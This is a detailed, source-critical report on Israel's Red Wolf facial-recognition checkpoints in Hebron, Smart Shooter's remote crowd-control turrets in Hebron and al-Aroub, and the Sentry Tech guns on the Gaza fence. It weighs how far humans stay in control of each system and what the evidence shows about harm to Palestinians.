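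|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Officials who registered him or gave him a permit | The soldier, who searches him and presses the button | The soldier, who can leave the turnstile locked |
| Yellow | Nobody, as far as the computer shows | The soldier, who phones for instructions | The DCL |
| Red | The security agency or other body that wants him arrested | The soldier, who locks the turnstile, and the troops who collect him | Unknown |

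The Civil Administration, which can cancel permits, and the Israel Security Agency, which has a large say in arrests, don't have to give the soldier their reasons. A Civil Administration lieutenant who served in 2021 described a related system, White Wolf, to Breaking the Silence. Settlement security coordinators and Border Police officers use it to check Palestinian workers. It shows whether someone has a restriction and whether the Israel Security Agency, the police or the army's Operations Branch ordered it, but not why. Only the lieutenant's unit could see the fuller records.

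If Red Wolf shows equally little information, a soldier can't tell whether an analyst entered a restriction that morning on good evidence or a clerk forgot to remove it years ago. The resident can't rebut the reason for the restriction either, because nobody tells him what it is. Under the procedure, only the DCL could look further into the case, and the operator was supposed to call it only when the screen turned yellow.

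According to Amnesty International, an operator used to tell soldiers by phone whether a person could cross and whether to arrest him. The calls were slow, but a soldier could mention that the man lived across the street and came home at that hour every day. The coloured light gives the soldier no way to pass on such information, and under the procedure for red he calls for an arrest team without first calling anyone who might check the record.

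### Whether the gate could decide by itself

Amnesty International describes the computer's part in these decisions more cautiously in its full report than in its press release. The report says that decisions about passage "could be" automatic, and that the system "may" deny entry to someone whose face it does not recognise. In the press release, Amnesty International (2023) writes that people with no entry in the database "will be denied passage".

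A video that Amnesty released with the report gives another account. Its narrator, the researcher Matt Mahmoudi, asks viewers to imagine a villager visiting a sick relative in Hebron. A yellow light appears on the guard's screen, the system stores the villager's face, and the villager notices nothing. At the next crossing, a guard he has never met greets him by name. The villager evidently got through on a yellow light, which contradicts the press release.

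The operator's account fits neither version very well. He said a yellow screen led to a phone call, after which the DCL might or might not let the person in. He released the turnstile himself with a button, and he said the soldier locks it for a red. By his account, the software identified people and looked up their status but did not operate the turnstile.

Amnesty based its "could be" on five people who suspected that facial recognition determined whether they could pass. They thought the system automatically relayed information to the soldiers, so even by their account a soldier still acts after the match and before the gate opens. Residents also can't see much of how the decision is made, because a locked turnstile looks the same whether a computer is holding it shut or a soldier hasn't pressed the button yet.

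The operator served in 2020, and Amnesty interviewed residents in 2022. The army could have connected the screen to the lock between those dates without much difficulty. But Amnesty cites nobody who saw a turnstile open or lock without a soldier operating it, so an automatic gate is possible but unconfirmed.

The soldier at the button is a weak safeguard if he always does what the colour suggests, because the gate is then in effect automatic.

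### When the soldier knows the resident and the computer does not

Mahmoudi, of Amnesty International, told the news programme Democracy Now! in May 2023 that Palestinians who used to rely on a soldier knowing them now have to rely on an algorithm recognising them. If the algorithm fails to recognise them, soldiers may hold them at the checkpoint and ask for a card to match with the face the camera has just captured. If he is right, soldiers now give less weight to their own memory of a resident than to the screen.

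Two residents, Ahmed and Hamad, told Amnesty International that to get through Checkpoint 56, people used to count on soldiers who weren't very interested, half recognised them and were sometimes lenient. Residents now say they never know whether they will be dealing with a person or the facial recognition system.

A soldier has an incentive to defer to the screen. If he lets in a man he has seen many times even though the computer labels him "unknown", and something goes wrong, he will have to explain why he ignored the label. He probably won't have to explain keeping the man waiting for an hour. A soldier who has just arrived in Hebron has even less reason to overrule the computer, since he doesn't know any of the residents.

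But the old arrangement was hardly good for residents, because it depended on the mood of whoever was on duty. The sergeant at the Shoter checkpoint in 2014 shows what that could mean for a man in his twenties. A quick green result might have helped such a man if it had spared him the search, but the operator still searched people after a green.

There is too little evidence of actual refusals to show that soldiers rely on facial recognition to bar residents. Eyad, who lives near the Ibrahimi Mosque, told Amnesty that soldiers can tell a man on his way home that his name isn't in the database, and then he can't pass. Amnesty presents this as an example of such reliance. But Eyad was speaking in general terms, not about a particular day, and he described a missing name rather than an unrecognised face. From 2015 to 2019 the army admitted only registered Palestinian residents to most of H2,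 and it still applied that rule in Tel Rumeida when Amnesty did its research. A soldier enforcing the rule with a printed list could tell someone the same thing.

The clearest cases date from 2019. Residents and humanitarian workers told Amnesty that soldiers expelled everyone who didn't live in H2, including relatives staying with families there, and then began summoning residents to Checkpoint 56 to have their faces registered. The soldiers took several pictures of each person. Ahmed said the authorities already had such records, because Palestinians have to register for their identity cards. Residents who refused lost access to their homes, and the army later enrolled them without telling them. They were kept out because their faces weren't in the system, but the army chose to impose this as a penalty, and soldiers could enforce it without doubting what they saw for themselves.

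The operator's attitude also suggests that soldiers don't always believe the screen. He regarded a yellow screen as the computer's mistake, and a soldier who thinks that way is unlikely to turn away a neighbour he recognises because of one.

A warning may be harder for a soldier to dismiss than a missing record. *Algorithmic State Violence* (2023), by the anthropologist Sophia Goodfriend, includes one such case, described to her by Issa Amro, a founder of the Hebron group Youth Against Settlements. He said that Blue Wolf had identified a 13-year-old girl as a security threat on her way home from school, and that the army held her for five hours. Amro campaigns against the system and was passing on someone else's experience. He didn't say whether the software had confused her with another person or found a wrong entry under her own name. If his account is accurate, the army held her that long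 even though the soldiers could see she was a schoolgirl.

An activist from the same group told Amnesty that on 11 June 2022, while he was guiding visitors around Hebron, a soldier talked with the visitors and then scanned the activist's face with his phone. The soldier detained him, tied his hands with plastic cuffs, took him to an abandoned house and threatened to kill him. No colour on the screen means that a soldier should do that. The soldier apparently learned from the phone whom he was dealing with, and he decided the rest himself. A soldier with full discretion could be more dangerous to the activist than one who only followed the colours.

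Both incidents happened away from the turnstile and involved Blue Wolf. For Red Wolf, the army has not published a log of each colour shown and each press of the button. Such a log would show how often soldiers let someone in when the screen indicated otherwise, or kept someone out when it showed green.

### What the army says the system is for

The army's public explanations mostly emphasise speed and precision. It acknowledged the surveillance programme in an online brochure, according to a Washington Post article in Stars and Stripes (2021). The article described the Hebron checkpoint cameras as a way to help soldiers identify Palestinians before they show their cards. On its website in 2020, the army said its new systems in the city let soldiers identify people and respond to incidents faster and at lower cost. Goodfriend reports that in October of that year Amit Cohen, a senior commander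 in the West Bank, promoted Hebron as a "smart city" with sensors that can distinguish the unusual from the ordinary and get information to soldiers quickly and accurately.

She also interviewed Dany Tirza, a retired general who planned the route of Israel's separation wall. He said the army used to treat every man between 17 and 25 as a possible terrorist, especially if he was single and came from a refugee camp, and still missed people. Then, he said, individuals who didn't fit the profile carried out attacks. He told her that facial recognition was a way to "find the right people, and leave everyone else alone", and that it reduced humiliation.

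Tirza has money at stake, since his company sells body cameras with facial recognition made by Corsight, the firm whose software the army has used in Gaza. His criticism of the older method is still credible, because the 2014 testimony describes a similar practice, in which soldiers singled out young men for rough searches because of their age and caught one wanted person. His claim that facial recognition leaves everyone else alone is weaker, because at the operator's turnstile a green led to a search of whatever kind the soldier chose instead of letting the resident walk through.

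Cohen promised quick and accurate information. That is consistent with the view of the first sergeant who told Breaking the Silence that the army collected faces for control, because soldiers identify people faster whether or not those people get home any earlier.

### The shooting at Judea Junction

On the morning of Friday 23 October 2026, two Palestinian gunmen from Hebron attacked soldiers near the city. The soldiers who died were killed at Judea Junction, a checkpoint outside Hebron, according to AFP and AP reports carried in Naharnet's *Two Israeli soldiers killed, 3 others wounded in West Bank attack* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Over 1,000 Palestinians displaced by IDF terror response in Hebron* uses the Hebrew name, Yehuda Junction, and places the checkpoint at the entrance to the city. It is not Checkpoint 56, which is inside Hebron between H1 and H2. News reports of the attack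 do not mention Red Wolf or show that the junction had facial recognition.

The gunmen arrived by car. Investigators think they meant to reach the main roads and attack civilians in Israel, but ran into troops on Route 35 (Bloemhof and Ben Kimon, 2026, *Hebron shooting leaves 2 critically wounded; IDF probes AFP photographer's presence*). They got out and opened fire, went back to the car for more weapons and ammunition, then climbed a fence and kept shooting. The gun battle lasted more than 20 minutes at close range. Other troops joined in, including a deputy battalion commander from a neighbouring sector, and soldiers then outflanked the gunmen and killed them. The army's chief of staff credited soldiers of the Home Front Command's Ari Battalion. Two soldiers died and three were wounded, and medics arrived during the shooting.

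The response depended on people. Soldiers fought the gunmen, others came to help, an officer left his sector to join the fight, and medics evacuated the wounded. Once the gunmen had started firing, a face match would have been of little use because everyone at the junction already knew they were attackers.

A match could have stopped them earlier only if a camera had captured their faces in time and a record had marked them as dangerous. The army linked both men to Hamas after the attack, but it is unclear from the reports whether either had been on a wanted list. If neither had, a working system might have shown green for both. A man with a rifle in his car can also avoid the turnstile queue, which is roughly what the Red Wolf operator said about the wanted men he never saw.

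The operation that followed the attack required far more people than the fight itself. *In response to terrorist attack, security forces launch counterterrorism operation in Hebron* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that the army, the Israel Security Agency and the Border Police had begun a joint operation. *IDF launches dayslong Hebron operation after terror attack kills 2 soldiers* (Bloemhof, 2026) reported that forces planned to search dozens of sites, question suspects and restrict movement to designated checkpoints for several days. Two days after the attack, The Jerusalem Post reported that the operation had displaced about 1,200 Palestinians from neighbourhoods near the junction. Hebron's mayor said that another 1,300 could lose their homes. The army said it was looking for militants and weapons and would demolish buildings. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel wrote to army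 commanders that no evidence connected the houses with the gunmen.

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office also told the security forces to cordon off Hebron and prepare to close the whole West Bank. According to Naharnet, it was the fourth time in a month that Israel had imposed restrictions across the territory, shutting the gates and checkpoints between Palestinian villages and the main roads. During such a closure, even a resident whose screen result is green can't pass, because nobody may open the gate. Physicians for Human Rights Israel, citing a Hebron ambulance driver, said that crews were handing patients from one ambulance to another at checkpoints. A six-month-old baby with a lung infection waited two days for a transfer from a hospital in Ramallah to Hebron.

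## The remotely operated turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub

Face matching at Hebron's turnstiles left the use of force to the soldiers standing there. In 2022 the Israeli army began testing remotely operated turrets, which let soldiers use some of that force from behind a wall. It installed them over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street and over the al-Aroub refugee camp. The checkpoint also has facial recognition, but there is no public evidence that a face match aims the turret at anyone.

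### Two installations in the autumn of 2022

*Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a page from the French academics' association AURDIP, reproduces the Haaretz article about the Hebron turret. The army had installed the turret above a roadblock where demonstrators and soldiers had clashed before. It could fire tear gas, stun grenades (which produce a flash and a loud bang) and sponge-tipped plastic rounds.

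The army called this a pilot. A spokesman said the army was looking into remote control for its approved means of crowd dispersal, and that this did not include live fire. The army already had a remotely operated gun with live ammunition on the Gaza fence, so leaving live fire out of this system was a choice. After the article came out, the army said the pilot would use only sponge rounds.

In November 2022, McNeil described the second site in the Associated Press report *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). Two turrets, each with a lens and a barrel, stood on a guard tower above al-Aroub. A photograph in the Los Angeles Times version (2022) shows them in place on 6 October. Haaretz had written in late September that Hebron was the only West Bank site, so the army probably installed the al-Aroub pair within the next two weeks. McNeil dated the Hebron turret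 to about a month before the November report. That is too late, because The New Arab had already reported Haaretz's story on 26 September, in *Israel installs remote-controlled weapons system at Hebron checkpoint, alarming Palestinians* (2022).

People in al-Aroub told the Associated Press that the turrets had drenched the camp in tear gas several times. By then the army listed tear gas among the turrets' munitions. Either the restriction to sponge rounds had applied only to Hebron, or the army had dropped it.

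Smart Shooter, a company based on a kibbutz in northern Israel, built the turrets. It is best known for SMASH, a rifle sight that helps soldiers hit moving targets. Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* reported that in 2022 the company's website advertised two turrets that carry assault rifles but did not show the Hebron model. Smart Shooter's *SMASH HOPPER* (2024) describes a turret of this kind that weighs up to 25 kg and can turn 20 degrees per second. The brochure lists only rifles as compatible weapons, so the West Bank turrets must be either a modified version or a different model.

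### From the soldier's choice to the shot

Smart Shooter's patent, its demonstrations of the rifle sight and its chief executive's remarks describe much the same method. The company has not published a manual for the West Bank turrets, and they may lack some of the options in the patent.

The soldier starts with live video. The company's patent, *Firearm, aiming system therefor, method of operating the firearm* (Ehrlich, 2018), describes software that picks out possible targets by their outline, movement or heat and highlights them on the display. According to Janes, the rifle sight shows the soldier a box around the target. The software therefore does part of the detection, although a soldier facing a crowd of stone-throwers needs little help noticing them.

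Next the soldier chooses someone and locks the turret onto them. Michal Mor, Smart Shooter's chief executive, told the Associated Press that a person has to select both the target and the munition. She said soldiers can follow specific people in a crowd and lock onto specific body parts. Ehrlich's design includes a non-lethal mode that changes where on the body the system aims.

From then on the software follows the chosen person from frame to frame. It compares him with fixed objects, such as a house or a tree, to work out how fast he is moving and how much the barrel is shaking. It gets the distance from a laser rangefinder or from his apparent size, since a man twice as far away looks half as tall. It combines these figures with the wind and the behaviour of the ammunition to calculate where the barrel has to point for the round to hit him.

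The computer also times the shot. Cox (2020), in *This 'Guaranteed Hit' Tech Could Be Added to Army's Next-Gen Squad Weapon*, quoted a company representative explaining the rifle version. He held down a button to find targets, released it to lock on, then held the trigger and lined up the crosshairs as the display indicated. The rifle fired when the computer predicted a hit. On a turret, motors move the barrel, so the operator probably has less to do after locking on.

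The definition of a "predicted hit" can be strict or loose. Ehrlich describes an "epsilon area" around the aiming point, and the gun may fire once the barrel points inside it. The area can grow when the air is calm and the target is close, and shrink when other people are moving nearby. At a setting of 50%, it is half the size of the target's outline. At 150%, it is larger than the target, which might suit a soldier under fire but would be a poor choice above a crowded street. The army has not said what setting it uses for the turrets.

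### Half a second of flight

The calculation matters because a sponge round is slow for a projectile. Neither the army nor Smart Shooter has said which round the turrets fire, but the 4557 sponge round gives realistic numbers. Israeli police have used it in East Jerusalem since July 2014, according to the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, or ACRI (2015). Combined Systems' specification, *4557 40MM Sponge, Smokeless, Spin Stabilized* (2021), lists a weight of 60 grams and a speed of 240 to 260 feet per second, or 73 to 79 metres per second.

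Suppose a man is walking across the line of fire 40 m away, and the round travels at 75 m/s. The flight takes 40 ÷ 75 = 0.53 seconds. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, he covers 1.4 × 0.53 = 0.75 m in that time, so a round aimed at the middle of his body would pass behind his back. The round would also fall ½ × 9.8 × 0.53² = 1.4 m, so if it were fired level at chest height, it would land near his feet.

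The table shows the same calculation for other distances. *Kinetic Impact Projectiles* (2022), part of Lethal in Disguise, a human rights project on crowd-control weapons, gives sponge rounds a minimum range of 10 to 15 m and a maximum effective range of 50 m.

| Distance | Flight time | Movement of a person walking (1.4 m/s) | Movement of a person running (4 m/s) | Fall of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
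| 15 m | 0.20 s | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 0.2 m |
| 40 m | 0.53 s | 0.75 m | 2.1 m | 1.4 m |
| 50 m | 0.67 s | 0.9 m | 2.7 m | 2.2 m |

These figures leave out air resistance, which slows the round and would make them all somewhat larger. A soldier with a hand-held launcher has to guess the corrections while people throw stones at him. A computer that measures distance and speed should do much better.

The system still needs accurate measurements. If the software estimates that a man is 40 m away when he is 35 m away, the round strikes about 15 cm too high. A shot aimed at the upper thigh could then hit the groin or the lower belly.

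The software also has to assume that the man will keep doing what he was doing, because the round can't be corrected once it is fired. If he stops just as the round leaves the barrel, it passes 0.75 m in front of him, where somebody else may be standing. If he bends to pick up a stone, his head may drop towards the height of his legs, where the soldier aimed.

These calculations concern only where the round lands, and would be the same for a man carrying a firebomb and a man carrying shopping. The soldier has to tell them apart when he locks on, then keep watching, because the computer may delay firing until a hit is more likely. If a man drops a stone and stands still with his hands up, he becomes easier to hit. The software would keep tracking him, and the soldier would have to release the trigger to prevent the shot.

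### Reports of a machine gun that fires by itself

Many readers first learned of the Hebron turret from reports that described it as an armed robot. Proto Thema's *Israel pilots robotic machine gun at West Bank checkpoint* (2022) took its account from The Telegraph. *Israel Deploys AI-Controlled Machine Gun at Hebron Checkpoint*, a computer-written entry in the OECD's public register of AI incidents, goes further and states that the system "autonomously tracks and fires at targets".

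The army described sponge rounds, which soldiers fire from 37 mm or 40 mm grenade launchers, so "machine gun" is the wrong term for a weapon that fires them. The mistake may come from Smart Shooter's publicity. Proto Thema quotes the company as saying that its system fits any rifle and takes only "minutes to master", but that describes the SMASH sight.

The claim about autonomy is also wrong, on the available evidence. At al-Aroub, according to McNeil, soldiers inside the guard tower select targets and press a button to fire. In Hebron, according to Israel National News, the soldiers in control are off-site. Mor said the operators "always have a man in the loop", who decides whether a target is legitimate. She has a commercial interest in saying so because she sells turrets, but the Associated Press's description of the tower supports her account.

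Her statement that a person selects the target is more informative than the phrase "man in the loop". Ehrlich's patent includes an optional mode in which a soldier, for instance one charging an enemy position, holds the trigger without locking onto anyone. The system then lets the gun fire only at things it classes as suspicious because of their movement or heat. Such a gun would still have a human in the loop, since it can't fire until he acts, but he wouldn't choose whom it hits. In another option, the system automatically locks onto the nearest possible target after each shot.

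No witness account or document indicates that the West Bank turrets have either option. The Hopper brochure does list "automatic" and "manual" ways of engaging a target, but it doesn't explain the difference. "Automatic" may mean only that the computer times the shot.

### What sponge rounds do to people

The army calls these munitions non-lethal. For sponge rounds, the record in East Jerusalem is hard to square with that word.

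In the summer of 2014 the Israeli police in East Jerusalem replaced a blue sponge round with the black 4557, which ACRI describes as twice as heavy and hard. By the following May, ACRI had testimony about ten people, six of them children, who had lost an eye. One was a six-year-old getting off his school bus. A 16-year-old, Muhammad Sunuqrut, died after a round hit him in the head, and a Palestinian pathologist who took part in the autopsy attributed his death to it. ACRI also used United Nations figures to count 1,003 people in East Jerusalem who needed treatment between June and December 2014, including 144 who were taken to hospital. The UN had recorded "rubber bullets", but Israeli law bars rubber-coated bullets in the city, so ACRI reasonably concluded that nearly all these injuries came from sponge rounds.

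Forces fired 57,000 sponge bullets in two years, mainly in East Jerusalem, according to figures that ACRI obtained through a freedom of information request and published in *Injuries caused by sponge bullets in East Jerusalem* (2016). ACRI later counted at least 40 people with serious, lasting injuries from about the same period, half of them children, or roughly one such injury for every 1,400 rounds. The true rate could well be higher, because ACRI could count only the cases it heard about.

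The round's energy helps explain why. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so a 60-gram round at 75 m/s carries ½ × 0.06 × 75² = 169 joules. A 1977 US Army study found that severe damage becomes highly likely at about 120 joules. The 4557 would have to slow to 63 m/s to fall below that. But the study used rubber balls about an inch across, and a 40 mm foam nose spreads the blow over about two and a half times the area. For this reason, Lethal in Disguise warns against judging a projectile by its energy alone.

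*Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, a medical review, concluded that no range of energies or speeds is known to be safe for eyes. In Israel, people suffered devastating eye injuries even where the authorities had set a minimum firing distance they believed was safe. The maker of the 4557 warns that a hit on the head, neck, chest or spine can kill.

Police caused the injuries in East Jerusalem, and ACRI's evidence does not involve turrets. There is no public count of people hurt by the West Bank turrets. But the police record shows how much depends on where a round lands. Police rules forbade aiming at the upper body, yet at least 47 of the people in the UN figures had been hit there. A fire-control system could have prevented many of these injuries if the officers aimed at the legs and missed, but it would have helped them hit the upper body if they aimed there on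 purpose.

### Better aim and a safer place to fire from

The army defends the turrets partly on grounds of accuracy. It told the Associated Press that the technology lets soldiers target "less sensitive" parts of the body, avoid bystanders and reduce inaccurate fire. This is plausible for sponge rounds. Lethal in Disguise found that stress makes shooters considerably less accurate and that they struggle to keep to minimum distances in a confrontation. A soldier in a tower, with a stable mount and a measured distance, has fewer of these problems. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also thought that better aim and the absence of emotion could reduce violence.

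Accuracy protects bystanders much less when the turret fires tear gas, because the wind carries the gas into nearby houses even if the canister lands exactly where the soldier wants it. Hussein al-Muzyeen, a shopkeeper in al-Aroub, said that people there had learned not to open a window or a door. Accuracy is the army's strongest argument, but it applies least to tear gas, which is what residents of the camp mostly complain about.

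They also say the turrets fire without warning. Kamel Abu Hishesh, a 19-year-old student, called the gun "very fast, even faster than the soldiers". A turret doesn't stop a soldier from using a loudspeaker first, so a missing warning would be a failure of the operators or their orders. But people in the street get some warning when they see a soldier step out and raise a launcher. They get very little from a barrel that is always on the tower and turns towards them now and then.

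The army's second argument is that the turrets make soldiers safer. Those inside the tower clearly are safer, since a stone can't easily reach them, but the benefit to the unit as a whole is less certain. Abu Hishesh described clashes almost every night in which soldiers stormed the camp on foot while the turret fired gas up and down the hill. If that was the usual pattern, the turret supported the raids, but soldiers still had to enter the camp to make arrests or search houses.

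Critics argue that the soldiers' safety makes the occupation easier for Israel to maintain, because force is easier to order and repeat when it puts no soldier at risk. Omar Shakir, then Israel and Palestine director at Human Rights Watch, spoke of a slide towards "digital dehumanization". Dror Sadot of B'Tselem said Israel was using technology to control the civilian population and pointed out that sponge rounds can kill.

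Distance could also make soldiers less likely to fire. A frightened soldier may fire because a stone is coming at his head, while an operator behind concrete can wait. Whether he does depends on his orders, his commander and how much trouble he gets into for a bad shot. Comparing the number of rounds fired and people injured at each site before and after the army installed the turrets would help show which effect is stronger, but the army has not published those figures. The reports of repeated gassing suggest that operators at al-Aroub were not especially reluctant to fire. But McNeil described 2022 as the deadliest year in the West Bank since 2006, so soldiers might have used as much gas without the turrets.

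The army also said that the system improves supervision. It could, because an officer can watch the same screen as the operator, and video recording, which Ehrlich lists among the uses of the design, lets someone check afterwards whether the firing was proper. The recording helps the people below only if an investigator watches it when one of them gets hurt. Issa Amro, the Hebron activist, told the Associated Press that residents feared the system would be misused or hacked and nobody would be held to account.

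Scharre warned that without international rules, it was only a matter of time before such systems used deadly force. The engineering step is small. Smart Shooter's Hopper uses the company's fire-control system to aim a rifle, and as far as outsiders can tell, the army's decision not to load live rounds is all that keeps them out of the crowd-control turrets.

### What became of the pilot

The army has not announced an end to the pilot, published an evaluation or said whether the turrets became permanent. In 2022 it declined to tell the Associated Press whether it planned to install more in the West Bank.

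Who Profits, an Israeli research centre that tracks companies involved in the occupation, lists the turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub and a third installation on a watchtower over Aida, a refugee camp in Bethlehem. The entry is undated but covers events of December 2023, so it is probably from 2024 or later. The entry doesn't establish that soldiers are still firing from any of the three towers in late 2026.

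Within months of the Hebron installation, Smart Shooter was taking a less-lethal version of the Hopper, marketed for crowd control, to an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, according to Shephard Media's *IDEX 2023* (2023). This version uses less-lethal ammunition and aims at the lower part of the target. Amro had objected in 2022 that Palestinians were not "a training and simulation for Israeli companies". The timing fits his complaint, but no public evidence shows that the company used results from Hebron to develop or sell the product.

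Israel's defence ministry has kept buying from Smart Shooter. Defence Blog's *Israel buys more Smart Shooter's AI-guided weapon station* (2026) reported a contract in June 2026 for Hoppers worth up to $2.5 million, with delivery by the end of the year. It followed an agreement in May worth up to 14.6 million shekels. According to The Jerusalem Post, 7.9 million of that was for options that the ministry may never take up. The newspaper lists uses including border security, shooting down drones and remote ambush. These orders show that the army likes the company's remote weapon stations, but they are poor evidence that the crowd-control pilot succeeded, because the standard Hopper carries a rifle.

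## The remotely operated machine guns on the Gaza fence

The Israeli army had been running remote weapon stations with live ammunition on the Gaza fence for about 14 years when it put crowd-control turrets over Hebron and al-Aroub in 2022. The state-owned company Rafael makes the Gaza stations and sells them as Sentry Tech. Soldiers call them *Roeh-Yoreh*, Hebrew for "Sees-Fires". These guns have killed people, and some of the young women who operate them have talked publicly about the work.

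### A machine gun in a tower

The gun sits at the top of an unmanned armoured tower about 4.5 metres tall and less than 2 metres across, according to StrategyPage's *Infantry* (2008). The gun's camera has night vision and zoom. By 2010 the army had added a radar for foggy days, according to StrategyPage's *Weapons* (2010). Fibre-optic cable connects each tower to an operator's station, and ground sensors and aircraft supply information about targets. A folding armoured shield covers the gun until the operator opens it.

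Most accounts give the guns' calibre as 12.7 mm, but Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* gives 7.62 mm. Defense News's *Israel Wants Robotic Guns, Missiles To Guard Gaza Border* (2007) reported that each gun could enforce a no-go zone nearly 1,500 metres deep, which fits the larger calibre better.

The number of guns is uncertain. PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, an investigation by The Washington Post and the documentary series Frontline, puts the towers every few hundred yards along a barrier about 64 km long. At one every 400 metres, there would be 160. But the control room at Yiftach, an outpost near the northern end of the fence, had only five guns. If the other four observation rooms also had five each, there would be 25, or one every 2.6 km. A gun with a range of 1.5 km can cover 3 km of fence, so 25 would be just enough to cover the whole barrier. Perhaps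 the towers are close together only at the busiest places.

The army wanted the guns because it was about to leave Gaza. Before the withdrawal in 2005, Gabi Ashkenazi, then the deputy chief of staff, said that Israel would have to make up for a lack of depth, meaning ground between its soldiers and an attacker. Defense Industry Daily's *Israel Deploying “See-Shoot” RWS Along Gaza* recounts that he planned to make up for it with time, by sending live pictures through a network so that commanders could choose when to respond. He also didn't want patrols to be "sitting ducks" for bombs and ambushes. The army kept infantry in reserve behind the guns.

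### From a figure near the fence to a shot

When someone approaches the fence from the Gaza side, a ground sensor may raise an alert, or an observer may notice them on her screen. At Nahal Oz, a base about 700 metres from the border, each observer knew one area well and scanned it with a joystick for four hours at a time, according to the Jewish news agency JTA. The base's observers watched 40 square kilometres divided into ten areas, an average of four square kilometres each.

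In Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016), the NPR correspondent Emily Harris reported that the observer in that room then zooms in and switches between colour, black-and-white and heat pictures. If the man gets too close to the fence, the observer marks the spot on her screen with a red diamond, which sets off a siren and puts his position on a map that everyone can see. The report then goes up the chain of command or out to soldiers in the field.

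Someone has to work out who a person near the fence is. Outside the control room, a soldier with binoculars pointed out a red tractor to Harris and said the driver was a farmer. He then said a man sitting by a motorcycle in an olive grove was a member of Hamas. Harris didn't record how the soldier knew. Rotem Horowitz, who watched the camera feeds at the Re'im base for two years until spring 2023, told PBS that operators had to be sure they could see a weapon and a threat before they acted. An observer who has watched the same fields for months has some advantage because she knows which farmers usually come and when.

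The operator needs an officer's authorisation to shoot, according to *Israel's Video Game Killing Technology*, a 2010 article by Jonathan Cook, a journalist based in Nazareth. Defense News described the same procedure in 2007. Neither account gives the officer's rank. Israeli sources have called the process complex but said it could take less than two minutes. In two minutes, a man walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about 170 metres, and a man running at 4 metres per second covers 480. At that time the army kept Palestinians out of a strip up to 300 metres deep inside the fence, which the runner could cross in 75 seconds. To shoot him before he reached the fence, the operator therefore had to start the process before he entered the strip or get an answer in under 75 seconds.

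The gun often serves as a warning. Opening the shield is reportedly enough to make many people turn back. Horowitz said operators usually fired near someone approaching the fence to scare them away, and acted against the person only if they kept coming and showed themselves to be a threat. Warning, the fifth of a guard's tasks, can therefore involve a heavy machine gun, and a person on the ground may find it hard to tell a warning shot from one that was aimed at them and missed.

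If the officer approves a shot at the man himself, the operator aims with the joystick and presses a button. Microphones on the tower let her hear the shot. Bar Keren, a 20-year-old operator, told the newspaper Haaretz that the job was "very alluring" but that not everyone wanted it, because it was not simple to pick up a joystick and kill.

After a shooting, the observers call troops to the fence and guide them, because the gun can't search a body, treat a wounded man or check whether he was carrying a bomb. The operators' public accounts mostly end with the shot, so it is unclear who collects the dead, particularly when they lie several hundred metres inside Gaza.

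*Women Soldiers in War Rooms on the Gaza Front* (Rotlevy, Harel and Daphna-Tekoah, 2024) is an oral history based on dozens of interviews. In it, an officer and former observer said she could give advice and push for a particular decision, but usually had no control over what followed a report. Often, she said, the battalion and brigade commanders had no control over it either.

### The people shot

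Cook reported that the army used the towers only for surveillance at first and later allowed operators to fire. According to him, the army refused to say how many Palestinians the guns had killed, but Israeli media put the figure at several dozen by 2010. The army did admit that the guns had killed at least two in December 2009, several hundred metres inside the fence.

Cook is a severe critic of the system and took his account of the control room from Haaretz, but his description of the authorisation is close to the army's own. The larger disagreement is about whom the operators shot. Horowitz's rule about seeing a weapon would protect a farmer. In 2007 a senior Israeli official told Defense News that nobody had "any business approaching our border fence", which is a much broader rule. Horowitz served more than a decade later, so the rule may have become stricter, or commanders may have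 applied it differently from one year to the next. Without a list of shootings and what each person was carrying, outsiders can't tell how well the operators distinguished fighters from farmers.

### Whether the guns were meant to fire by themselves

Operators press a button after someone has verified and authorised the target, according to Defense News. The same article quotes a goal of creating "a truly closed-loop sensor-to-shooter system". The rest of that sentence describes systems that work together on a single network, so the phrase could simply mean that a sensor's report reaches the operator's screen without a phone call, rather than that the gun fires as soon as a sensor detects someone.

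Defense Industry Daily wrote in 2007 that the system still needed a human to activate and fire it "for now". This was the website's own comment, not an army plan. Together the two articles suggest that people involved with the project were thinking about more automation, but they don't show that the army ever decided to let the guns fire without an operator. In every later account, an operator fires them.

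The army doesn't appear to have explained why it kept the operator, but conditions at the fence suggest some likely reasons. Farmers work on land near it, and Israeli military vehicles drive on both sides of it, so a gun that fired at any warm, moving shape could hit a farmer or an Israeli patrol. Operators also used the guns mainly to frighten people off, which requires judging whether someone has understood the warning. And a human operator caused little delay as long as the army expected one or a few people at a time.

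### What the observers could do on 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, more than a thousand Hamas fighters disabled cameras, guns and communications along the fence and broke through it in about 30 places. They and others who followed killed around 1,200 people and took about 240 hostages.

In 2025 the army published its inquiries into the October 7 attack. Krämer (2025), in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks*, reported that the army had found serious mistakes in the period before the attack. The findings on Nahal Oz, released in early March, include a detailed timeline of what the observers saw. The table follows Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*.

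| Time | In the observation room | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 06:31 | An observer reports the first group before it breaks through the fence. | The sector's deputy battalion commander warns all forces by radio. |
| 06:33 | Another observer reports an explosion at the fence. | A company commander tells everyone to prepare. |
| 06:38 | A third observer reports a new breach about a kilometre from the base. The observers try to get mortar fire from the Pega outpost. | Pega is under attack, and communications are failing. |
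| 06:42 | Captain Shir Eilat, the observers' officer, gives all forces a full picture of where the attackers and Israeli units are. | The brigade sends reserves towards Nahal Oz. |
| 07:08 | Eilat hears attackers approaching the door. | More than 40 attackers break through the base's weakened defences. |

Detection worked, at least in the first minutes. By 06:31, observers at another base had reported more than 100 attackers breaking through at ten points, according to Ynet's *IDF base captured for hours*.

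Video shows one tower near Kissufim firing at fighters as they approached the fence. The Washington Post verified footage of attacks on at least two other towers, but couldn't tell how badly they were damaged. An observer from Nahal Oz told Rotlevy and colleagues that Eilat, who died that day, fired at the attackers with Sees-Fires and killed some of them before the system stopped working altogether.

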